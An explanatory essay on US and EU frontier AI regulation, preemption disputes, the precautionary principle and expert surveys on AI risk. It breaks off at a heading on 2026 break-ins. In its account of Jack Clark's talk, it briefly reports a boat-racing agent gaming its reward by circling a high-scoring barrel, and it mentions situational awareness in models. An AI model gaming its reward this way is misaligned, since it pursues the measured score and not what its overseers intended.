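# Does precautionary AI regulation slow development, and should developers' conduct affect their say in the rules?

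## The dispute, the parties and the rules now in force

AI regulation consists of the laws, agency rules and public promises that govern how companies build and sell artificial intelligence. Much of the argument over it concerns frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The main American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX). Some legislators want precautionary rules for these companies, which restrict an activity or set conditions on it before anyone has shown its harm. Opponents answer that such rules slow development and cost more than they save. The companies also lobby on the rules that will bind them, and people disagree about whether a company's promises and past behaviour should affect how much say it gets.

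### The exchange of October 2025

Both disputes came up in a public exchange between Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI. Clark gave a talk at a conference in Berkeley and published the text in his newsletter on 13 October 2025. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) compares the public to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom and turns on the light. The child finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but the public, Clark wrote, finds "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

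Clark called himself "deeply afraid", partly because he thought that language models trained to be helpful posed a problem he had seen at OpenAI. In 2016, he and Dario Amodei (now Anthropic's chief executive) described an AI agent they were training there on a boat-racing game. The agent learned to ignore the finish line and circle through a high-scoring barrel, setting itself on fire each time, because its training rewarded only the score. Clark's other reasons were that Anthropic's newest model showed more signs of situational awareness, sometimes acting as though it knew it was a tool, and that AI systems had begun to write parts of the code for their successors.

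The policy he asked for was milder than his imagery. He wanted the public to force developers to publish data on jobs, their users' mental health and misaligned systems, meaning AI whose goals differ from what people want. But he also said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a plan to use one.

Sacks replied on the social network X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending rules or regulators towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. Sacks added that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

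Part of this charge is about cause and effect. Sacks held that fear had led state legislators to pass laws and that those laws were hurting startups. Anyone can investigate that without knowing what Clark privately believes. The rest is about motive. Sacks claimed that Anthropic spreads fear because it expects to gain from the resulting rules. If that were true, lawmakers would have reason to discount what Anthropic tells them, but they would not know whether the rules were bad. A company can lobby for a sound rule out of self-interest, or be sincere and still wrong about the danger. Sacks made both claims in the space of two sentences, and the replies tended to mix them too.

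Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said that Anthropic had backed SB 53, California's transparency law for large AI developers, only because Congress had not acted. He shared some of Sacks's worry about overregulation, since he wanted light disclosure rules early to avoid the "reactive, restrictive" treatment he thought the nuclear industry had received. A week later, Amodei (2025) pointed out in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million and that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers. He also addressed Anthropic's motives, noting that it gives up revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

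Others questioned Sacks's motives in turn. Gizmodo observed that he had made much of his own fortune by investing in technology companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm had put money into Anthropic, defended the company as "one of the good guys". All four men had ties to the industry. By December Amodei was meeting administration officials and senators in Washington, which *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) described as an effort to mend relations.

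### How rules are made

A statute is a law that a legislature passes, normally with the signature of the president or a governor. It binds companies until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. Congress is slow to pass statutes. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

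Statutes often leave the detail to an agency, which publishes a draft rule, takes written comments from anyone, considers them and issues a final rule with the force of law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the House, would work this way. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), it would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security with the power to make rules after public comment. Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks (their published policies on which risks they test for and what they will do if they find them) and rules for licensing the outside bodies that check them. A company that lost the argument in Congress could use the comment period to argue over what the minimum requirements should be.

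An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. The president can use one to tell agencies to sue, spend or withhold money within their existing powers, and the next president can revoke it. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company has no legal duty to keep, such as the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Liability is a duty, decided by a court, to pay for harm that has already happened. It can apply even if no regulator foresaw the harm, although a company that expects to pay may take more care beforehand.

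Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can state in a statute that it displaces state law, or a court can find that the two conflict. A federal "ceiling" forbids states to demand more than the federal rule does, while a "floor" sets a minimum and allows stricter state laws. An agency can preempt state law only with authority from Congress. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, and this limit has shaped most of what has happened since 2025.

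### The fight over preemption

State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Companies dislike having to meet different duties in each state. Republicans in Congress tried to spare them this by attaching a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to that summer's large budget bill, but offered no federal rules in exchange. Amodei called the moratorium "too blunt", according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. The vote was a defeat for the White House, and three months later, in October, Sacks complained of a "state regulatory frenzy".

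The administration then turned to measures that need no vote in Congress. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Butler is right on the narrow legal point, because the order itself repeals nothing and the task force has to win its cases.

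A lawsuit can still put pressure on a state before any judge rules. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, and in May 2026, before either suit was decided, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices to the public. EPIC complained that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". It is hard to say whether the suits caused the retreat, because Colorado's legislators had already amended the act once. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5, a broad AI bill, even though CCIA had asked him to veto it.

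In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, asked for comment on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC answered that the commission has no such power. An agency uses a policy statement to explain how it interprets the law, but courts can interpret the law differently.

Congress, meanwhile, has produced drafts. On 20 March 2026 the White House asked it for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in the same month Senator Marsha Blackburn released a proposal that would override at least some state laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated the 269-page Great American AI Act. It would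 have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years but let them regulate how the models are used. In exchange, it would have put into federal law the substance of the leading state safety laws, those of California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Trahan's office.

The bargain drew opposition from several sides. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* listed industry, civil society and labour groups among the opponents. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

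On 23 July the sponsors introduced the part on frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, but states would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses and people who use AI, and their protections for minors. On 19 November Trahan published a summary that changes this narrow ceiling on state law to a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. She has not yet released the full text, and much depends on who decides whether a state law is "more protective" if, for example, it demands stricter audits than the federal law but fewer incident reports.

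No federal statute has displaced the state AI laws. A frontier developer in the United States is subject to those laws and to the general law that applies to any business. Of the state AI laws, SB 53 is the most clearly aimed at frontier developers.

### Who wants what in December 2026

Trump's own statements have shifted. On 13 September 2026 he warned against slowing AI down but did not rule out some guardrails, as Duster (2026) reported in *Trump warns against slowing down AI*. A day later he declared "I am the Hoax Buster" and dismissed the fear that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World", according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). He also presented himself as a sufficient guardrail, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Two weeks after that he signed the White House accord and praised the companies' "self-policing". By 9 November he was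 open to guardrails again, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), which largely returned him to his position the day before the "hoax" posts. His administration's formal request to Congress is still the light national standard from March.

Sacks left the adviser's post that month. Reuters reported that he would co-chair the president's council of science and technology advisers. Its members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen, according to The Daily Signal.

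Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are now more likely. The states want to keep their powers, and 26 attorneys general from both parties also urged Congress to legislate on AI safety and transparency (Chen, 2026, *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*).

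The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. American companies that sell there have to comply, whatever the US government decides.

Anthropic wants a federal standard and supports some state laws until there is one. It was the only major AI company to back SB 53 publicly. OpenAI said after the law passed that it could "live with it". xAI has sued Colorado. The heads of Anthropic, Google and Meta, OpenAI's president and Musk all signed the September accord, which says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Amodei, Anthropic's head, has also called for a slowdown in AI development. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that he said at the signing that the way to address the risks was "still under discussion".

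CCIA represents the wider technology industry and wants a single national rulebook. In November 2025, its chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate is poor evidence that state laws slow adoption, because it rests on CCIA's own assumptions about how fast adoption would be without them.

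Investors are divided, as Hoffman and Sacks showed. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the November elections, and Smith links the fall to the new Congress. The change of Congress may have contributed, but share prices fall for many reasons, and a new Congress could worry investors for reasons other than AI rules.

Civil liberties groups such as EPIC mainly want the states to stay free to legislate. Some AI safety groups want much more than any bill now in Congress contains. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a new public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI development.

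## What makes a rule precautionary

California's SB 53 puts duties on developers before anyone has shown that a frontier model causes mass harm, as would a ban on training new models. Both are precautionary in the broad sense, so the term alone gives a company very little information about what it would have to do. Much of the confusion about the term comes from the precautionary principle, an idea from environmental policy with more than twenty published definitions. These range from some that require almost nothing of an innovator to at least one that is impossible to satisfy.

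### The weak and strong forms

The precautionary principle emerged in West Germany in the 1970s as a response to acid rain, pollution of the North Sea and similar problems (Kaivanto 2025, *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*). Its supporters often cite asbestos. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that by the time scientists had established the link between asbestos and lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. A regulator who waits for proof of harm may therefore act too late to prevent it.

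The weak form of the precautionary principle holds that uncertainty about a danger is no reason to do nothing about it. The standard text is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off "cost-effective measures". This demand is modest because it covers only grave harms and cost-effective remedies, and it does not specify who must prove what.

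The strong form requires the innovator to prove safety. Its best-known statement comes from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin, convened by the Science and Environmental Health Network, an American environmental group. The participants declared that the proponent of an activity "should bear the burden of proof". Their statement also drops two of Rio's conditions, as it covers any threat of harm to health or the environment and does not mention cost.

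A burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, but not how much evidence is enough. The Wingspread participants left that threshold open. In testimony to the US Senate in 2002, Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, called for risky activities to be stopped "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Kaivanto calls this the "super-strong" form and notes that, read literally, it demands more certainty than a criminal court does.

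Critics often treat Blackwelder's version as the whole principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a misconception, because most people who want to reverse the burden of proof have a lower threshold in mind. Their practical reason for reversing it is that a company has to study its product to show that it is safe, but can be better off not studying it if it may sell until somebody else proves harm.

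### The opposite default

Permissionless innovation is the policy of allowing new technology by default and dealing with harms as they appear. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute (a free-market think tank), popularised the term. His version allows an exception when someone makes "a compelling case" that an invention will bring serious harm, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the restriction.

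The "innovation principle" is a newer and vaguer idea. A forum of European industrial companies began promoting it in 2013, asking EU institutions to assess fully how each proposed rule would affect innovation. It could mean only that regulators have to count the benefits a rule would delay or destroy, or, more ambitiously, that they have to avoid any such loss. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, went further in 2019 and urged policymakers to reject precaution for AI altogether. Kaivanto describes that position as a mirror image of the super-strong form of the precautionary principle.

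In the EU, the precautionary principle has more legal weight than the innovation principle. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) notes that precaution has been in the EU's treaties since Maastricht in 1992. The innovation principle has appeared mainly in policy documents, according to Reins and Ala-Lahti's *Innovation, precaution, and sustainable development in EU environmental law* (2025).

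### Sunstein's objection

The most influential attack on the strong form came from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that it "leads in no direction at all".

He interpreted the strong form as requiring regulation whenever an activity poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But regulation creates possible risks of its own. It can take away something that would have saved lives, or push people towards a more dangerous substitute. The principle therefore forbids the activity, the regulation and doing nothing, because each poses a possible risk.

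Long testing of medicines keeps some harmful drugs off the market but also keeps good drugs from patients who need them. A ban on nuclear power probably means burning more coal. Sunstein also cited the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who feared that strict limits on arsenic would close some local water companies and leave their customers digging wells with even more arsenic in them. In each case the precautionary principle seems to give clear advice only because people consider one risk and forget the other.

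*AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that AI could speed up the development of medicines, diagnostics and self-driving cars. If so, a rule that delays AI might lead to deaths, and the strong form of the precautionary principle would forbid the rule as well as the technology.

Sunstein did not object to the weak form, which he called a truism. He thought it was still worth stating because, in one survey, nearly a fifth of Americans opposed costly steps on global warming until people were "sure" it was a problem.

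Defenders of precaution reply that he attacked a straw man. Most versions apply only to serious dangers, and acting and not acting seldom do equal harm, so a regulator can usually tell which is the more cautious choice. This works well for asbestos but less well when both sides predict disaster, as they do over AI. Some people fear losing control of the technology, and others fear losing the lead in it to China. Ignoring all dangers below some fixed standard of evidence does not help either. Steel points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that the contradiction returns as soon as the precaution's own dangers meet the same standard.

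### Gardiner's answer

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to defend the precautionary principle by narrowing it. He started from maximin, a rule for choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Maximin is foolish as a general rule. If one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5, maximin requires choosing the first, which gives up a chance of 15 to raise the worst outcome from 5 to 6.

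Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, argued in 2006 that the rule makes sense when four conditions hold:

- Nobody knows the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could turn out unacceptably badly.
- Those bad outcomes are realistic.

Buying insurance is his everyday example, and he thought that climate change was a leading candidate among public problems.

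The first condition may well hold for AI. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* lists AI among the problems that may involve outcomes people can imagine but cannot assign probabilities to. The second condition is much harder to meet, because someone who expects AI to cure cancer will not accept that giving up the gains is a small matter.

Steel objects that the conditions make the choice too easy. If a cheap precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe, everybody will take it, whatever principle they follow, and real policy problems are rarely like that. In *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) make a similar point about climate change, which was supposed to fit the conditions best. They argue that nobody knows in enough detail what a working carbon-free energy system would look like or how to build one in time, and that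 the measures for building it may carry catastrophic risks too.

AI policy has the same difficulty. A disclosure law requires giving up little but provides no assurance against catastrophe. A worldwide halt to frontier training might provide more, but its opponents would never call the losses small. So far nobody has proposed an AI rule that clearly meets all of Gardiner's conditions.

### Steel's answer

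Steel wanted a principle that could also handle the expensive cases. In his account, any use of it has to specify how bad the harm is, how much is known about it, and what precaution to take. One version bans an activity if it might cause irreversible harm. Another requires a substitute, where feasible, if there is some scientific evidence that the activity will cause such harm.

He then requires the precaution to be proportionate, meaning consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring cheaper precautions among the consistent ones.

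The rule "if something might possibly cause a catastrophe, ban it" would require a ban on frontier AI. But a ban might possibly cause a catastrophe too, for instance if AI would have found the treatment for some future pandemic. The rule would therefore also forbid the ban, and Steel would reject it for this contradiction. A version that requires more evidence, such as a credible scientific case that the catastrophe could happen, avoids the contradiction if the danger from AI meets that standard and the danger from the restriction does not. The regulator can then look for the least burdensome restriction that gives enough protection, which might be an audit.

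The regulator no longer has to choose only between banning and allowing. This matters because the criticism that the precautionary principle causes paralysis applies especially when officials use it for yes-or-no decisions, according to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*.

Steel's answer to Sunstein seems to me the better of the two, but it does not resolve the hardest part of the AI dispute. People who disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe will also disagree about whether the evidence is good enough.

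### Counting both errors

Kaivanto, of Lancaster University, argues that weak precaution and a weak innovation principle are compatible because both require the regulator to weigh the consequences of false alarms (restricting something safe) and missed dangers (allowing something harmful).

The argument uses signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about making decisions from unreliable evidence. Suppose that a technology is either harmless or harmful, and that tests give it a danger score. Harmful technologies tend to score higher, but the two groups overlap. The regulator picks a cut-off and restricts whatever scores above it. A low cut-off produces more false alarms, and a high one more missed dangers. The cut-off *x*\* with the lowest expected cost satisfies

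$$\frac{f(x^*\mid \text{harmful})}{f(x^*\mid \text{harmless})}=\frac{P(\text{harmless})\times C(\text{false alarm})}{P(\text{harmful})\times C(\text{missed danger})}$$

The left side is how much more likely the score *x*\* is for a harmful technology than for a harmless one. On the right, *P* is the probability of each case before testing, and *C* is how much worse each mistake is than the right decision.

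Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of harm is 10% and that a missed danger is 900 times as bad as a false alarm. The right side is then 0.01. Suppose also that the scores of harmful and harmless technologies follow bell curves of the same width. If the two averages are only one standard deviation apart, the best cut-off is so low that more than 99.9% of harmless technologies would score above it. Testing would almost never change the decision, so the regulator should restrict at once. If the averages are three standard deviations apart, about half of harmless technologies would score below the best cut-off, so waiting for the result is worthwhile.

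Under weak precaution, a regulator should restrict a technology at once if missed dangers are far worse than false alarms. If false alarms are far worse, then under the same formula the regulator should allow the technology at once, as under the weak innovation principle. In between, the regulator should wait and monitor. The strong forms of these principles do not fit the formula because their supporters treat one of the two errors as infinitely bad and will not trade it against anything.

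The compatibility arises partly because Kaivanto defines the weak innovation principle in terms that parallel weak precaution. Still, the model shows that a regulator cannot judge whether "precaution" is justified without naming a measure, because a ban and a reporting duty do different amounts of harm if they turn out to be mistakes. It also shows that people who accept the same method can want opposite things. If they do not trust the science at all to tell harmful from harmless technology, even a slight difference in how they weigh the two errors leads one group to demand a ban and the other to demand no rules.

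Kaivanto also describes a limit of the model, which needs estimates of how serious each mistake would be. Those estimates depend on how people will use the technology. For a medical device, a regulator can make them in a "sandbox", a small supervised trial. General-purpose AI models, the kind frontier developers make, have no fixed list of uses, and Kaivanto concludes that the method cannot handle them.

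### What AI rules require before release

Sunstein reports that the legal scholar Richard Stewart divided precautionary rules into four types. The mildest merely allows regulators to act despite uncertainty. The second requires a margin of safety, the third requires the best available technology, and the fourth prohibits an activity until its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk. Sunstein added a fifth type, which requires those who expose others to a possible risk to disclose it to them. The main AI rules and proposals range from disclosure to prohibition.

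| Rule | What it covers | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Licence on the aviation model | In aviation, every new airliner design | The maker shows that it meets the standards, and the regulator has to agree |
| Hawaii bill of 2024 (not enacted) | AI products in general | The developer proves safety to a state office |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | The developer tests the model and may not release it if the risk is unreasonable |
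| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | All such models, with stricter duties above 10^25 operations | The developer documents the model and, above the threshold, tests it and reduces its risks |
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations, with the main duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | The developer publishes a safety framework and a report on the model |
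| New York's RAISE Act | The same thresholds as SB 53 | The developer publishes a safety framework and a report on the model |

Aircraft makers carry the burden of proof, but they know what they have to prove. The Federal Aviation Administration requires the maker of a new airliner to show that a catastrophic failure is "extremely improbable", which its guidance puts at about once in a billion flight hours. Companies meet this very strict standard. AEI describes a similar arrangement for new drugs, which companies have to test extensively before the Food and Drug Administration will approve them. Amodei and others have proposed licensing for frontier AI. A licensing agency would first have to decide what counts as proof, because nobody can calculate a failure rate for a language model the way engineers can for a hydraulic system.

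The Hawaii bill named the precautionary principle. Its drafters wanted to regulate any "substantial possible risk" even where "the supporting evidence is speculative", which is very close to the definition Sunstein formulated and rejected. The bill called for "affirmative proof of safety". Reason magazine took this to mean proof that a product will never harm anyone anywhere, but the passage it quotes sets no standard of proof.

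SB 1047 took a different approach. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year. But no official would have had to approve a release. The developer would have made the judgement itself, and if the attorney general disagreed, the state would have had to prove its case in court.

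Reason magazine criticized an early draft of California's SB 1047 that would have created a new state regulator for frontier models and included criminal penalties. In August 2024 legislators removed that regulator and the penalty for perjury, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. He objected that it singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not they were used in a risky setting.

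The EU AI Act regulates both uses and models. It bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring, even if a developer can prove its system is safe. For "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, the provider must ensure that the system is checked against the Act's requirements before sale, and usually does the check itself. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026.

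Developers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The developer must notify the Commission, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A company can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, but it has to make that case itself. The company does not need permission to release the model, although the Commission can later restrict or recall it and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

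SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law. Large developers write their own safety frameworks, covering risks such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The state does not approve the framework, but it can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking it, so a voluntary promise becomes binding once the company publishes it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Companies with lower revenue are only partly exempt. If they train a model above the computing threshold, they must still publish a basic report and disclose incidents.

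Sunstein suggested matching the response to the strength of the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm justifies research, stronger evidence justifies disclosure, and still stronger evidence justifies controls. By that standard, legislators need less evidence of harm to justify SB 53 than to justify an aviation-style licence. Showing that licensing would be ruinous therefore doesn't count against SB 53.

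The RAISE Act became less precautionary during negotiations. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought most of the text into line with SB 53. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than SB 53's, and added an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. When the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a large developer in New York will have to publish its safety policy and follow it, but will not have to prove that its model is safe.

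## When fear is a good reason for a rule

People who call an AI law "fear-based" can mean that fear led legislators to pass it, that the fear goes beyond the evidence, or that the law is bad. Sacks conflated these claims when he complained about a "regulatory frenzy". Critics often argue as though a law must be bad because fear led legislators to pass it.

In 1937 an American company sold a medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, made with a poisonous solvent. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Public alarm helped push Congress to require evidence of safety before a new drug went on sale. The fact that frightened people wanted this requirement is no reason to repeal it.

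Exaggerated fear is more relevant, because a legislator who overestimates a danger will impose too heavy a burden to reduce it. But a reporting duty that is easy to meet may be worth having even if the danger is a tenth of what its sponsors believed. A law against a real danger can also fail to reduce it. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, criticizes proposals in Utah and Washington that would make AI companion services remind users, sometimes hourly, that they are using AI. Users may learn to ignore the reminders even if the worry behind them is well founded.

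### Why people misjudge danger

People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the availability heuristic. In an experiment they published in 1973, they played people recorded lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had the sexes reversed. Of 99 people asked which sex had more names on the list, 80 wrongly chose the one with the famous names. In the same way, a plane crash on the news can make flying seem more dangerous than it is.

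Strong feelings can also make people nearly indifferent to the odds, which Sunstein calls probability neglect. In 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid a bad outcome. The median answer was $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10. The students only imagined the shock, but the result suggests that once an outcome is frightening enough, learning that it is unlikely does little to calm people.

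In the late 1970s, Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both put nuclear power first, while a group of risk experts put it twentieth. Slovic later found that much of the public's reaction depended on what he called dread, which is high for dangers that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The more dread a hazard aroused, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it. He did not attribute this to ignorance alone. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths per year, and a person can reasonably care about other things, such as whether the victims chose the risk or how bad the worst accident could be.

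In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein used availability and probability neglect to explain why people who favour precaution notice one danger and forget the others. The vivid danger comes to mind first, and they pay little attention to how likely it is. Officials then respond to the public's demands. He proposed that experts weigh costs and benefits before the government acts, with some extra caution about catastrophes.

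Decades of films have made an AI takeover easy to picture, and it would be uncontrollable and catastrophic. Sunstein's account therefore predicts that people would fear it even if the evidence for it were poor.

But people also neglect dangers they have never experienced. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues showed this in 2004 with a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the people who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who had to learn the odds by sampling outcomes on a computer. Many in the second group had drawn so few samples that they had rarely or never seen the large loss. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so people might be too calm about one for the same reason. Sunstein accepts that availability can make people either overestimate or underestimate a risk. These findings are a reason to distrust strong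 feelings about AI, including confidence that nothing will happen, but they can't be used to estimate how large the danger is.

### What AI researchers expect

The best-known attempt to measure expert opinion is a series of surveys by the research project AI Impacts. AI Impacts presents the 2024 survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle sums up the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2023 survey was larger and has drawn the most argument. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report its results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, with answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues.

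All respondents got a general question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each then got one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Outcome | Answers | Median probability | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
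| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The third outcome is one way for the second to happen, so it cannot be more probable, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. Respondents also gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but did not give the same chance for every occupation until 2116, although the two are nearly the same thing. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that such differences are a reason to doubt the forecasts' accuracy.

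Only 15% of the people contacted for the survey took part. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the survey would exaggerate the worry. Critics thought its results overstated the danger, for example in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considered the possible effect of uneven response rates in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the results. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, the true share giving at least a 10% chance of disaster would be about 20%, not 40%.

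Self-selection can matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience's average answer to a similar question was about 50%. The average for the corresponding question in the 2023 survey was 16%.

In *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Grace's strongest evidence is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of such machines also gave a median of 5%. Fear of AI is unlikely to have drawn those people to the survey. So the 5% was probably a common opinion among AI researchers in 2023, although that does not make it a good estimate.

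Other groups gave lower estimates. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Grace and colleagues cite, "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave a median of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100. AI experts in the same tournament gave 3%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least worried. They may be overlooking risks, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about safety.

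Even a 0.38% risk would be very serious if the estimate were right, because in a world of about 8 billion people it amounts to some 30 million expected deaths. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether any of these estimates is reliable enough to use in such a calculation. In one study of members of the public, changing the format of the question changed the estimated risk by a factor of nearly a million.

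The researchers' fears also don't translate directly into a policy. In the 2023 survey, 35% said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. Most (55%) thought that people's concerns about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. The researchers agreed far more about AI safety research, with 70% saying that society should give it a higher priority.

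### The break-ins of 2026

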